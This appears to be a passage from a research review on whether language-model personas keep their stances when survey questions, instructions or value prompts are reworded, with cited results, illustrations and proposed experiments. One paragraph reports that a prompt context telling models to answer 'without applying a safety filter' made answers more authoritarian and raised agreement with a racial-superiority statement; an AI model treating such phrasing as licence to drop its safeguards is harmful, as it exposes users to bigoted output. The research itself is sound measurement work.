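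In their main text, Bang and colleagues compare 0.90 with at most 0.86 on Qwen, using figures from the last column. Those are the best values that any amount of sharpening could produce, so they make the baselines look better than they would in use. A baseline presumably needs heavy sharpening to reach 0.86, which reduces realism. At the settings the researchers chose, the gap is much wider, 0.83 against at most 0.44.

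The personas that are most reliable on reworded questions are not necessarily the least sensitive to wording. The noisiest baseline on Qwen had a reliability of 0.33 with identical wording, and no baseline fell below 0.32 with reworded questions, so it lost at most about 0.01. Its answers already varied so much at random that rewording could hardly lower its reliability further. The new personas lost 0.12 on Qwen and 0.23 on Gemma.

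A standard correction from psychology can remove the effect of random answering by dividing the correlation between the two wordings by the correlation between two answers to the same wording. If the second wording is as reliable as the first, the corrected correlation is about 0.87 for the new personas on Qwen and 0.81 on Gemma. These figures estimate how well a persona's underlying position under one wording predicts its position under the other. They suggest that rewording noticeably changed the personas' order, although most kept roughly the same place. For the steadiest baselines on Gemma, the corrected correlation is at most 0.91, so it is unclear whether the new personas are less sensitive to wording than those baselines.

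The design also removes wording effects that personas share. Before correlating the answers, Bang and colleagues calibrated each set separately so that the share of each party choosing each option matched a real survey. If the second wording made every Democrat two points more favourable, calibration would remove that shift. Even without calibration, a correlation ignores any shift that is the same for everybody. Shared shifts caused Helm and Priebe's false alarms, and they could move a population of personas from majority support to majority opposition while the correlation stayed close to 1.

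Each question had only one alternative wording, so a single clumsy paraphrase could account for much of a question's loss. The human benchmark comes from people who answered the same wording twice. Rewording would probably have lowered their correlation too, so the ratio of 1.01 on Gemma compares personas on a harder test with people on an easier one.

### Reactions to a news frame

Bang and colleagues' second experiment does have human answers for each version. In the original study, people rated federal spending in five areas, some of them after reading a news-style text about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. The researchers simulated 400 respondents for each of the four texts. These texts add information and emphasis, so a changed answer isn't strictly a flip. But real people's reactions show how big a change is reasonable.

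People's support for spending on the topic of the text shifted by an average of only 0.10 standard deviations. Demographic personas shifted by 0.64 on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma. Before any sharpening or calibration, the new personas shifted less, by 0.39 on Qwen and 0.31 on Gemma, but still three to four times as much as people.

The demographic personas on Qwen reproduced the pattern of human reactions well. Across the 20 combinations of text and spending area, their effects correlated at 0.85 with the human effects but were much larger. This may be because real respondents have other reasons for their opinions on crime spending besides the paragraph they have just read, while a persona made of six demographic facts has few. Richer personas shifted less, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

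### Steadiness when nothing changes

To interpret how much answers change when a question is reworded, readers need to know how much they change when the same question is repeated. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) provides a large set of such retest data for moral questions. The researchers had 15 models play 100 characters, each of whom answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test that covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They sent every prompt ten times with the same wording at a temperature of 0.1, so their "moral robustness" measures consistency across repetitions, not rewordings.

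The score is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, while DeepSeek V3 and the two Grok 4 models scored about 3.3. If nine of the ten ratings are identical and the tenth differs by one point, the standard deviation is 0.32. A model would score about 108 if this happened for about 3 in 100 combinations of character and question, and about 3.3 if it happened for nearly all of them.

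Most of those stray ratings wouldn't count as flips. Half of the questionnaire asks how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, so those answers don't support or oppose anything. On the other half, a move from 4 to 5 only strengthens an agreement. The retest rate, as this report defines it, must therefore be lower than the share of unsteady answers, but Costa and colleagues don't report by how much.

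Robustness still differed greatly between companies. Model family explained 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and size within a family had no systematic effect. Both Claude models were by far the steadiest, followed by the Gemini and GPT models and then the rest. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that the later stages of training determine robustness. That is plausible, but the families also differ in many other ways, including how their interfaces handle temperature.

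Claude's steadiness doesn't seem to come from the persona having no effect, because the characters' average ratings differed about as much on Claude as on the other models. Across the 15 models, steadiness within a character and variation between characters had a correlation of −0.03.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Bang and colleagues ran a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that every type of persona was at least as reliable as people on identical prompts. The demographic personas scored 1.38 before calibration. The high retest rates on Qwen are thus a problem of particular open models, and chance may explain few of the flips in a current closed model. The rewording check covered only Qwen and Gemma, so it is unknown whether rewording would change GPT-6.1 Sol's answers.

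### Rewording the instruction

Studies of prompt rewording are larger and tend to summarise their results as positions on a political map. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models prompted with short persona descriptions, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". For 20,000 personas, they compared the original instruction with three rewordings and left the test's 62 statements unchanged.

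The first rewording asks for an opinion from the persona's perspective. The second asks which position the persona would most likely take, and the third begins "You are" followed by the description. Predicting a person's answer is a different task from answering as that person, and a model might reasonably predict a stereotypical answer even if it would play the persona as an individual.

On a map where each axis runs from −10 to 10, rewording the instruction moved the average persona by between 0.29 points (Qwen2.5 7B) and 1.57 points (Mistral 7B). Larger models were no steadier. The three with 70 billion parameters or more moved by 0.35 to 0.85 points, even though they had been very stable when the researchers changed only the order of the answer options, with shifts of 0.09 to 0.30.

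The number of flips implied by a shift like Mistral's depends on how the test is scored. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They found that 43 statements affect the social axis, and that changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the score by 0.47 points on average. Mistral's social score moved by 1.51 points, which could come from about three answers changing from one extreme to the other or, if the four options are evenly spaced, from about ten changing by one step. Some of those steps would cross from agree to disagree, and others would only go from "agree" to "strongly agree".

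These are also net figures for the average persona, so opposite moves cancel out. The true flip rate could be much higher than the shift suggests, or lower if some answers move a step without changing sides.

In Mistral, the smaller model, adding the label "left-libertarian" to the persona descriptions moved the average social score by 1.25 points, less than rewording the instruction did. In Llama 3.1 70B, adding "right-authoritarian" moved it by 7.18 points, while rewording the instruction moved it by 0.54.

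Debevc and colleagues varied many more parts of the prompt at once. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with and without one of five political personas (the four corners of the map and a centrist). For each combination, they drew 300 prompts that differed in language, instruction, answer format, option order, introductory context and persona wording. The statements appeared in 14 languages but were never paraphrased.

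Language was among the strongest influences and often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instruction wording, persona wording and option order also had significant effects on both axes in all seven models above 1 billion parameters. With 5,400 prompts per model, almost any real effect will be statistically significant, so the size matters more. These effects are small compared with the distance between personas. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire, while the standard deviation across prompts could be as low as 0.49 for the Marxist. No rewording in the set would make the two hard to tell apart. This is weaker evidence that the Marxist's answer on a particular policy is stable, because each score adds up dozens of answers, and several can flip without changing the total much.

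One of the supposedly neutral introductory contexts told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversations where the model answered freely before choosing an option, this context was associated with scores that were 0.6 to 3.1 points more authoritarian in all 12 model variants. Without a persona, agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on a scale with only three steps. Following such an instruction isn't evidence of instability, so counting the changed answers as wording effects would overstate the model's sensitivity to wording.

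Debevc and colleagues also compared the Qwen models with reasoning switched on and off, using matched English prompts. With reasoning, the social scores varied less across prompts in all 24 combinations of model and persona condition, and the typical spread was a little over half as large. The economic scores varied less in 16 of the 24. This is better evidence that reasoning steadies answers than Madur's ten pairs of moral scenarios, though the two modes also used different temperatures and length limits. The average economic score was also 0.33 points further left with reasoning.

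### Instructions that aim at realism

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* compared 14 instructions and reported that rewording had a modest effect on how well the simulated answers matched real ones. According to the appendix, this comparison tested country prompting, in which the model answers as a typical resident of a country, so it is weak evidence about personas with value profiles.

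The 14 instructions are surprisingly different. Some tell the model to prefer moderate answers when uncertain, while another tells it to be decisive because people rarely choose the exact middle of a scale. If a country's average answer is about equally accurate under opposing instructions, the averages must be fairly robust. But the error measure compares country averages, in which individual changes of stance can cancel out.

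Bang and colleagues wrote five instructions for their mixed-views baseline and picked the one that worked best on half of their main survey, an instruction to think about the person's own life and experiences. On the other half, it gave slightly more realistic results than the original wording for both models. On a different survey with Gemma, it gave worse results, with a correlation error of 0.92 against 0.82 for the original. Reliability hardly changed in either case.

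When an instruction is tuned on one set of questions, some of the gain will probably be lost on another set. Two instructions can also produce personas that are equally consistent but hold different opinions, and a retest would not reveal that difference.

### Rewording the persona

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of the persona prompt in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They took three ways of assigning a role from a review of 47 papers: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a short interview in which the persona states her gender and ethnicity. They combined these with three ways of conveying the demographics, one of which used only a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia", and wrote each of the nine resulting formats in two phrasings. Five open models answered 100 opinion questions as members of eight demographic groups.

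The interview format significantly reduced the distance between the simulated answers and each group's real answers in four of the five models. When the prompt named the demographics outright, the format cut the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 in OLMo 2 7B, the model whose answers were closest to real opinion. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. Switching between the two phrasings had a significant effect in two of the five models, and this effect was always smaller than the largest effects of format.

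Lutz and colleagues included the second phrasing as a control, to check that their main results didn't depend on the wording, and it worked for that purpose. It doesn't show whether individual answers changed sides between the phrasings, because the answers under two phrasings could be equally far from real opinion and still differ on many questions.

Two of the largest models in the study, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers on this measure. Lutz and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence, as Llama 3.3 70B gave a single option more than 99.9% of the probability in 88% of cases. A persona on such a model would have a retest rate close to zero, so nearly all of its flips on reworded questions would be due to the wording.

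A format change can also alter who the persona is. "Ms. Garcia" implies an ethnicity without stating it, and the models sometimes made unintended inferences from names, such as treating some surnames common among Black Americans as those of people living in France. A changed answer might then reflect a different persona, which is the same difficulty as with "very important to you" and "sacred to you".

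Another robustness check in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* comes closest to testing the effect of rewording a value profile. Its personas consist of sentences that a language model writes from a real respondent's survey answers. The researchers had both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write these sentences and found no significant difference in how well the personas predicted national averages. So a profile's exact wording may not matter much for averages, as long as the profile conveys the same survey answers.

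### The results side by side

The table includes Helm and Priebe's shoppers, because their experiment also reworded what a fixed persona responds to.

| Study | What changed | Personas | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Question wording, one new version | Demographics, engagement, values and issue positions | Reliability relative to people | 0.83 on Qwen and 1.01 on Gemma; baselines at most 0.44 and 0.89 |
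| Helm and Priebe | A customer's remark | Shoppers described by demographics | Share of the wording effect common to all personas | 0.09–0.48 |
| Costa and colleagues | Nothing | 100 short character descriptions | Spread of ten repeated ratings | About 30 times smaller in the steadiest model than in the least steady |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | Instruction | 20,000 short character descriptions | Movement of the average persona on a map from −10 to 10 | 0.3–1.6 points |
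| Debevc and colleagues | Instruction, persona wording, language and format | Five political personas | Spread of scores on the same map | Often 0.5–0.8 points for language alone |
| Lutz and colleagues | Persona format and phrasing | Eight demographic groups | Distance from real answers | Phrasing significant in two of five models |
| *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* | Instruction | Typical residents of a country | Error in national averages | Modest effect |

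No row contains a flip rate under rewording, and the measures differ too much to rank the studies by how sensitive their personas were. Subtracting the no-persona rates from these figures would not show whether a persona makes a model steadier. For example, no figure here is comparable to Llama 2 70B's flip rate of at most 5% on paraphrased policy statements.

Measuring the missing number would take little compute. Bang and colleagues released their code with both wordings of the 14 questions, and running 311 personas through the questions once took Qwen about 25 minutes on one 24 GB graphics card. Two passes, one for each wording, would provide 4,354 comparisons. Because the model returns probabilities, the same passes would also give the retest rate for each wording, and hence the excess. The tester would have to skip the calibration step so that shared shifts stay visible, and report the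 result with and without sharpening. Two more passes without a persona would show what the persona adds.

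## Whether stronger value prompts reduce sensitivity to wording

When rewording a question flips a persona's answer, a tester may be tempted to describe the persona's values more forcefully. In theory, this can help, since someone who cares a great deal about tradition should give the same answer to any fair wording of a question, while someone who cares only a little might waver. But a stronger profile can also push a model towards a tie, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in practice.

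### An illustration in log-odds

The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the log-odds that a model supports a policy are the sum of three parts:

log-odds of support = default + push from the value profile + shift from the wording

At log-odds of 0, support and opposition are equally likely, and positive log-odds favour support. This model's default is 0.5, or a 62% chance of support. One wording of the question adds 1 to the log-odds and another subtracts 1.

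| Push from the profile | Support under the two wordings | Most likely answer | Excess flip rate, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% and 38% | Flips | 19 points |
| +2 | 97% and 82% | Support both times | 2 points |
| −0.5 | 73% and 27% | Flips | 21 points |
| −2.5 | 27% and 5% | Oppose both times | 5 points |

A profile that agrees with the model's default answer makes that answer less sensitive to wording at any strength, and a push of more than 0.5 stops rewording from flipping it. A profile that opposes the default must first cancel it, which happens at exactly −0.5, where the model has no preference and the wording decides the answer. Rewording stops flipping the answer only when the push goes beyond −1.5.

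In this example, strengthening the opposing profile increases sensitivity to wording only a little before reducing it, because the model starts close to a tie. The increase is larger when the model has a firmer default. With a default of 2 (88% support) and no profile, the same two wordings produce an excess of only 5 points. If half the personas then get a push of +2 and the other half a push of −2, the average excess rises to 11 points, because the opposing half lands exactly on the tie. Doubling both pushes to +4 and −4 lowers the average to 2 points. So a moderately strong set of value profiles could make answers flip more often than they do without a persona, even though a very strong set would make them flip less.

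Models seem to have firm defaults on some values. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models psychological questionnaires under hundreds of random demographic personas. On items about harm and fairness, around 90% of the answers fell on two neighbouring options out of six. On items about loyalty, authority and purity, that share was 62–68%. The personas had no value profiles, and a Peruvian farm manager has no particular reason to care less about harm than a Danish clerk, so we would expect some of this uniformity from people too. But it suggests that a profile has to move a model's answers further from their default to make it care little about harm than to make it respect authority.

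The sum of three parts also fits the finding in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that flips concentrate near the decision boundary, but it doesn't fit the large effect on questions the models were certain about. Real shifts probably vary a lot in size, and a few large ones can flip even a confident answer.

The weakest assumption is that the profile and the wording act separately. A model prompted with a persona that strongly values tradition may react more strongly to the word "traditional" in a question. If a profile push of −2.5 also increased the wording shifts from 1 to 3, support would be 73% under one wording and less than 1% under the other, so the answer would flip despite the strong profile.

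*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that stronger value prompts reduce sensitivity to wording. It compares the internal activity of small Qwen and Llama models when they express a value because a prompt told them to and when they express it unprompted. The two patterns partly overlapped. The part that appeared only with prompting also made the models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. A forceful value prompt might therefore make a persona more obedient, and a more obedient model could also respond more to hints in a question's wording. This is speculation, but it's a reason to measure the effect instead of assuming it.

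### Ways to raise steering strength

"Stronger" can mean several things in a persona prompt. The table gives an example of each for a persona that values tradition.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare value word | Answer according to the value of tradition. |
| Definition | You value tradition, which means following cultural, family or religious practices. |
| Stated intensity | You strongly value following cultural, family or religious practices. |
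| Explicit instruction | Choose the answer that best fits this value, whatever you would otherwise say. |
| Selected values | On this question, the values that matter most to you are tradition and security. |
| Prior answers | Asked how important religion is in your life, you answered "very important". |

Some of these methods change who the persona is. If a prompt turns someone who slightly values tradition into someone who strongly values it, a lower flip rate doesn't help anyone who needs to simulate the original person. Adding a definition describes the same person more clearly. An explicit instruction falls between the two because it keeps the stated values but directs the model to ignore everything else about the person, which probably makes the simulation less faithful.

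Mentioning only some of a persona's values can increase the push by hiding a conflict between them. If tradition pushes a persona towards opposition by 2 and compassion pushes it towards support by 2, the full profile has no net push, but a prompt that mentions only tradition has a push of 2 towards opposition. Including the persona's earlier answers in the prompt can instead give the model too much information. An earlier answer about whether euthanasia should be legal nearly gives away the answer to whether it is morally acceptable, so a persona that answers consistently across wordings may just be repeating its prompt.

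Researchers can also steer a model without words, by adding a direction that represents a trait to its internal activity. They can vary the strength of this steering continuously. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model had to choose five statements that fitted it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the researchers increased the steering strength, its choices switched at unevenly spaced points. When the prompt also contained a description of a character, that description dominated the model's behaviour.

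### What the steering studies found

Most studies of value steering measure whether the model expresses the value, but don't vary the wording of the questions. Their results still matter here because they show how strongly a method steers the model, and a method with little effect is unlikely to stop many answers from flipping when a question is reworded.

In 2024, Moore and colleagues tried steering models with only the name of a value. The models answered a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire by choosing between "This person is like me" and "This person is not like me". Before each item, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Answer according to the value of self-direction". If the models understood these words, naming the value an item measures should have influenced the answer more than naming any other value. But the unrelated values usually had more influence, and the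 researchers concluded that they couldn't steer the models this way.

Moore and colleagues' conclusion may be too pessimistic because of how they measured influence. They took the model's answer with the value word and calculated how much the word had raised that answer's probability. Suppose a model without any value word already calls a creative person "like me" 95% of the time. Naming self-direction can add at most 5 percentage points. Naming conformity might change the answer to "not like me" and raise that answer's probability from 5% to 70%. Both reactions would be sensible, but conformity would rank as far more influential on an item about self-direction. Moore and colleagues also tested paraphrases in a separate experiment without value words, so their data don't show whether value words made answers less sensitive to wording.

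Short descriptions worked much better in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced "Value Anchoring", which adds "Answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws" or "being humble and avoiding public recognition". Six models rated all 57 items of the longer questionnaire under each anchor. The researchers then compared the correlations between values in the models' answers with those in data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

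On a measure of distance from the human pattern, where 0 is a perfect match, Google's Gemini Pro scored 0.11 with anchors at temperature 0. It scored 0.87 without a persona and 0.71 when the persona was only a title and surname. The one-line anchor also affected values it didn't mention. Ratings rose for values next to the anchored one on Schwartz's circle and fell for those opposite it. Gemma 2 9B came close to the human pattern even without anchors, scoring 0.12 with names and 0.11 with anchors at temperature 0.7.

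Each value in that questionnaire has three items, which could be mistaken for three wordings of one question. They are different questions. For the value of power, one item is about wanting recognition and another is about taking charge of decisions, and a person could easily agree with one and not the other. Value Anchoring therefore made personas more coherent across related questions, but Rozen and colleagues didn't test paraphrases. (Anyone who reuses their list of descriptions should check the two entries for power, dominance over people and control of resources, because the printed list appears to have them the wrong way round.)

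In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) extended the anchors with four intensities: strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects and strongly rejects. They tested ten models on 32 values with 500 prompts. A judge model scored each response from −10 to 10 by ranking it against texts whose intensity on the value was already known.

These labels affected some models much more than others. Scores for Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed little, especially when the prompt told the model to reject a value. Even "strongly rejects" left their benevolence scores near the default. Scores for Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed a lot in both directions. The effect also varied by value. Conformity scores hardly changed in either direction, hedonism scores were easier to raise than to lower, and security scores were often so high by default that they had little room to rise.

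So a label such as "slightly rejects" doesn't reliably predict how much a prompt will shift a model's answers. The same words could leave one model at its default, bring a second to a tie, and move a third to the opposite side. Combining values made the effect even harder to predict. When a prompt set intensities for five values at once, the value marked as strongest largely determined the response, and negative instructions mostly weakened a value without reversing it.

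Kim and colleagues report rewording only the judge's prompt in their main experiments. Paraphrasing it changed direct ratings by an average of 3.6 points and ranking-based scores by 2.3. These are large changes on a 20-point scale, so testers who use a judge to study steering should keep its prompt fixed.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh provide the best evidence for selecting values rather than using the full profile. Their system multiplies each value's relevance to the user's problem by its importance to the user, and uses the result to choose two values for the prompt. The prompt also names up to two relevant values that the user cares little about, so the model can play them down. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the user's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking expressed in the advice was 0.372 with this prompt, 0.292 with the full profile, and 0.131 without personalisation. The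 three conditions ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Telling the model less about the user therefore made it follow the user's values more closely. But the push was still modest. When human readers rated the responses on a six-point scale, the selected values scored only 0.19 points higher than in ordinary responses. Fine-tuning the model on individual values as well raised the correlation to 0.522, while the automatic rating for logical quality fell from 3.81 to 3.41 out of 5. (Human raters saw a smaller drop, from 4.04 to 3.88.)

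Users who prioritised power or achievement got the worst match, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because those values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. If they are right, a stronger prompt could make answers more sensitive to wording for these users in particular, since partly offsetting the default may leave the model close to a tie between answers. Their main experiments didn't reword the users' problems, so this remains a prediction.

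Prior answers also appear to carry useful information. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which a person's earlier survey responses predicted later ones better than any group label did. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* turns such responses into short persona descriptions. Kim and colleagues used them indirectly, by building value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data. Compared with naming the group alone, the profiles improved predictions of the group's most common answer by an average of 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. This is evidence that the profiles move models toward the right answers, but it is little evidence about whether those answers would stay the same if the question were reworded.

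### A misleading drop from 9.3% to 1.7%

The published figures that look most like an answer come from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. This produced 15,000 questions with four actions to choose from. They used four tasks:

- Rating the 40 items of a Schwartz questionnaire.
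- Freely choosing the most appropriate action.
- Choosing the action that best reflects a given value.
- Choosing as a person who strongly holds that value.

For each task they used five versions of the prompt, each rewritten by a different language model, and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across versions divided by the mean). It was 9.3% for the questionnaire, 2.5% for free choice, 1.8% when the model had to pick the action that reflected a value, and 1.7% when it had to act as a person with that value.

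These numbers don't show that wording matters less when a prompt says more about values. The experiment reworded only the instructions and kept the scenarios and actions the same across all five versions. The questionnaire prompts also differed from each other far more than the scenario prompts did. One questionnaire prompt told the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state, while another asked for its default behaviour. The rating scale also changed, with "somewhat" meaning 4 in one version and 3 in another. The free-choice versions hardly differ, except that one asks for the "most appropriate action" and another for the "single best action".

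Comparing free choice with assigned values is fairer, since both use the same scenarios, but the comparison is distorted by the coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the mean. In free choice, the measure is how often the model chose each value, which averages 10% across ten values, so a coefficient of 2.5% is only about a quarter of a percentage point. With assigned values, the measure is accuracy, which was in the high 80s, so a coefficient of 1.7% is about 1.5 percentage points. The results therefore varied more in percentage points with an assigned value than without one, although neither coefficient is a flip rate.

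The five persona prompts give better evidence about steering strength. One simply asks the model to impersonate a person with the value, while another opens with "IMPORTANT" in capitals and says the value is fundamental to the model's identity. All five name the value, define it and give examples. Since accuracy varied so little between them, emphatic wording probably adds little once the prompt has explained the value.

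Asking directly for the action that fits a value also worked slightly better than asking the model to be a person with that value. The direct version averaged 88.7% accuracy across four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most accuracy under the persona version, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance. It suggests that an explicit instruction to follow a value influences a model's choice more than a description of somebody who holds it, at least when one of the options was written to express that value.

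### The closest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to vary both steering strength and question wording while measuring changes in stance. Bang and colleagues reworded questions for their Latent-Predisposition Personas but didn't vary how forcefully the prompt stated the values.

The closest experiment is in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), which strengthens a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) by amplifying its effect on the model's token probabilities by an adjustable amount, α. The researchers wrote five versions of a system prompt for IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. Without amplification (α = 0), accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% across the versions. At α = 1, every version gained between 5.4 and 7.2 points.

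The paper reports that amplification also reduced the variance between versions. The reduction can't have been large, because even if the worst version gained the full 7.2 points and the best only 5.4, the gap between them would have shrunk by only about a quarter, from 7.0 points to 5.2. The test again reworded the prompt rather than the question, and it used a task with right answers. In the illustration, rewording the system prompt changes the push from the profile, while rewording the question changes the shift. A method that reduces variation in the push may not reduce variation in the shift.

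*Steer Model beyond Assistant* also found that the best strength depends on the task. For following instructions, raising α to 2 often reduced accuracy, probably because it made the text less coherent. For behaviour that conflicts with the model's training, such as adopting a politically charged persona, an α between 1 and 2 worked best. This fits the idea that a profile needs a higher α when it opposes the model's default behaviour.

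Another approach directly reduces the shift caused by rewording. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) took pairs of prompts with the same meaning and forced the model's internal states for the two to match at a chosen depth. In one small Qwen model on a science test, doing this three-quarters of the way through the network cut the average difference in an answer's log-probability from 2.49 to 0.73, so a typical twelvefold difference in the answer's probability became twofold. The method requires both wordings at once and access to the model's internals, so it isn't a practical way to run a persona. But it shows that a model's sensitivity to wording can fall without any push towards a value, so an experiment on value prompts should distinguish reduced sensitivity from a push towards the value.

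No experiment has measured how much, if at all, stronger value prompts reduce sensitivity to wording, and they might increase it for personas whose values oppose the model's default. Researchers can average over wordings to get a steadier estimate of average support, but they would need such an experiment to learn whether stronger prompts help each persona keep its stance.

### An experiment that would measure it

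The experiment can reuse most of the minimal design for a rewording test, with steering strength as an extra factor:

1. Choose 40 questions with ten checked wordings each, and run them without a persona to find the default log-odds. The set should include firm defaults as well as near-ties.
2. Write ten value profiles. Before seeing any answers, several people judge whether each profile favours support, favours opposition or has no bearing on each question.
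3. Write every profile at four strengths, where each level adds to the one before: the bare value word, its definition, the statement that the person holds it strongly, and an explicit instruction to answer by it.
4. Ask every wording under every profile and strength, each time in a new conversation.

That makes 16,000 combinations, plus 400 without a persona. At the speed Bang and colleagues reported for Qwen, reading the option probabilities once for each would take about an hour and a half on one graphics card. Sampling five answers for each from a closed model would mean collecting 82,000 answers. Models that are easy to steer and models that are hard to steer could give opposite results, so it would be sensible to include one of each.

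The analysis should first check that the four levels differ in strength, with average support moving further in the profile's direction at each level. If the bare value word doesn't move the average, as Moore and colleagues' results suggest is possible, the flip rate at that level can't show how strength affects sensitivity to wording. Profiles irrelevant to a question serve as the control. If a forceful but irrelevant profile also reduces flips, that reduction comes from the forceful tone or the extra text.

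Next, the researcher calculates the excess flip rate at each strength, separately for profiles that agree with the default and profiles that oppose it. If the illustration is roughly right, the rate falls steadily in the first group but rises before it falls in the second. Pooling the groups could hide that rise completely. With the default of 0.5, for instance, the average over equal numbers of agreeing and opposing profiles falls at every step, even while the rate for opposing profiles is rising.

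The researcher should also compare the log-odds of support across wordings. If the gap between two wordings stays the same while the answer flips less often, the stronger prompt has only moved the answer away from a tie. The persona's answers will then be steady when its values clearly favour one side, but as sensitive to wording as before when its values conflict. If the gap shrinks, the stronger prompt has made the model less sensitive to wording, and answers should also become steadier on questions where the persona's values conflict. Log-odds are unreliable near certainty, where the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% support is larger than the difference between 50% and 90%, so very confident answers need separate treatment.

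*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) provides a useful starting point for the statistics. It steered models internally at 11 strengths and measured how far added context changed their moral choices. For each kind of context, it then fitted a line with this form:

change in preference = intercept + slope × steering strength + scenario effect + error

The scenario effect accounts for some scenarios being more sensitive than others, and resampling whole scenarios gives a confidence interval for the slope. The proposed experiment would use the gap between wordings instead of the change in preference, and questions instead of scenarios. If the flip rate rises and then falls, a straight line can't describe it, so the analysis would need a curve or a model based on how far each answer is from a tie.

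Forty questions should be enough to detect a worthwhile effect. Because each prompt strength is tested on the same questions and wordings, differences between questions mostly cancel out. If the change in excess flip rate between two strengths varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change is accurate to about ±3 points. A fall like the one from 19 to 2 in the illustration would be easy to detect, but testing a model whose excess starts at only 5 points would require more questions, or questions on which its default is close to a tie.

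## Checking that a stable persona still responds to content

A persona that gave the same answer to every question would have a flip rate of zero. Some models do answer this way. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire without any persona. Five models picked the same number for every item, even when the items described opposite traits, such as worrying and staying calm. Four of the five are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the fifth has 30 billion.

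A persona can also be stable because the model ignores the profile and gives its default stance, or because it reduces the profile to a stereotype. To rule these out, a tester has to change things that should alter the answer and check that the answer changes.

### Five controls and an invented example

The persona, item and numbers in this example are invented. Marta is a 58-year-old florist with this value profile: "Respecting local traditions and customs is very important to you. Trying new things is not very important to you." The item is "Is it acceptable for the town to tear down its old market hall and build a modern car park?" Over ten wordings, the model answers yes 2% of the time as Marta, with a flip rate of 4%. Without a persona, it answers yes 20% of the time, with a flip rate of 32%, so the profile seems to have made its answers much steadier.

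| Prompt | Yes answers (invented) | What a failing model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Negated item | 90% | Keep saying no, because it prefers that word |
| Stakes reversed | 85% | Keep saying no, because it reacts to the topic |
| Opposite profile | 60% | Stay near 20%, because it ignores the profile |
| Irrelevant profile of equal length | 8% | Move as far from 20% as it does with the real profile |
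| 100 personas with Marta's values | 3%, against 30% of matching people | Give the stereotype's answer nearly every time |

Negating the item detects a preference for one answer word. If the tester replaces "acceptable" with "unacceptable", Marta should switch from no to yes, and she says yes 90% of the time. Meyer and colleagues' formula for separating stance from bias also works for yes/no answers. The average of the two yes rates, 2% and 90%, is 46%, so Marta has a bias of 4 points towards "no". Half the difference between them is 44 points out of a possible 50, which is a strong stance against the car park. A model that said yes 2% of the time to both versions would have a bias of 48 points and no stance.

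Meyer and colleagues found that this bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on the personality questionnaire, compared with 9–16% among people. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still biased. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the bias can go either way, with some models strongly favouring yes and others strongly favouring no. Perfect reversal is too strict a standard, since even the students tested by Ceron and colleagues reversed their answers only about 85% of the time.

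Reversing what is at stake shows whether a model responds to the proposal or only to its topic. The new item is "Is it acceptable for the town to tear down its modern car park and rebuild the old market hall?" The wording is almost the same as the original, but yes is now the answer that fits traditional values. A model that objects to every demolition would pass the negation test, because it would correctly call the original plan unacceptable, but it would fail this one. The clinical study that reversed which treatment a patient preferred used the same kind of control. Several people should check the reversal first, because someone who hates building work could oppose both plans.

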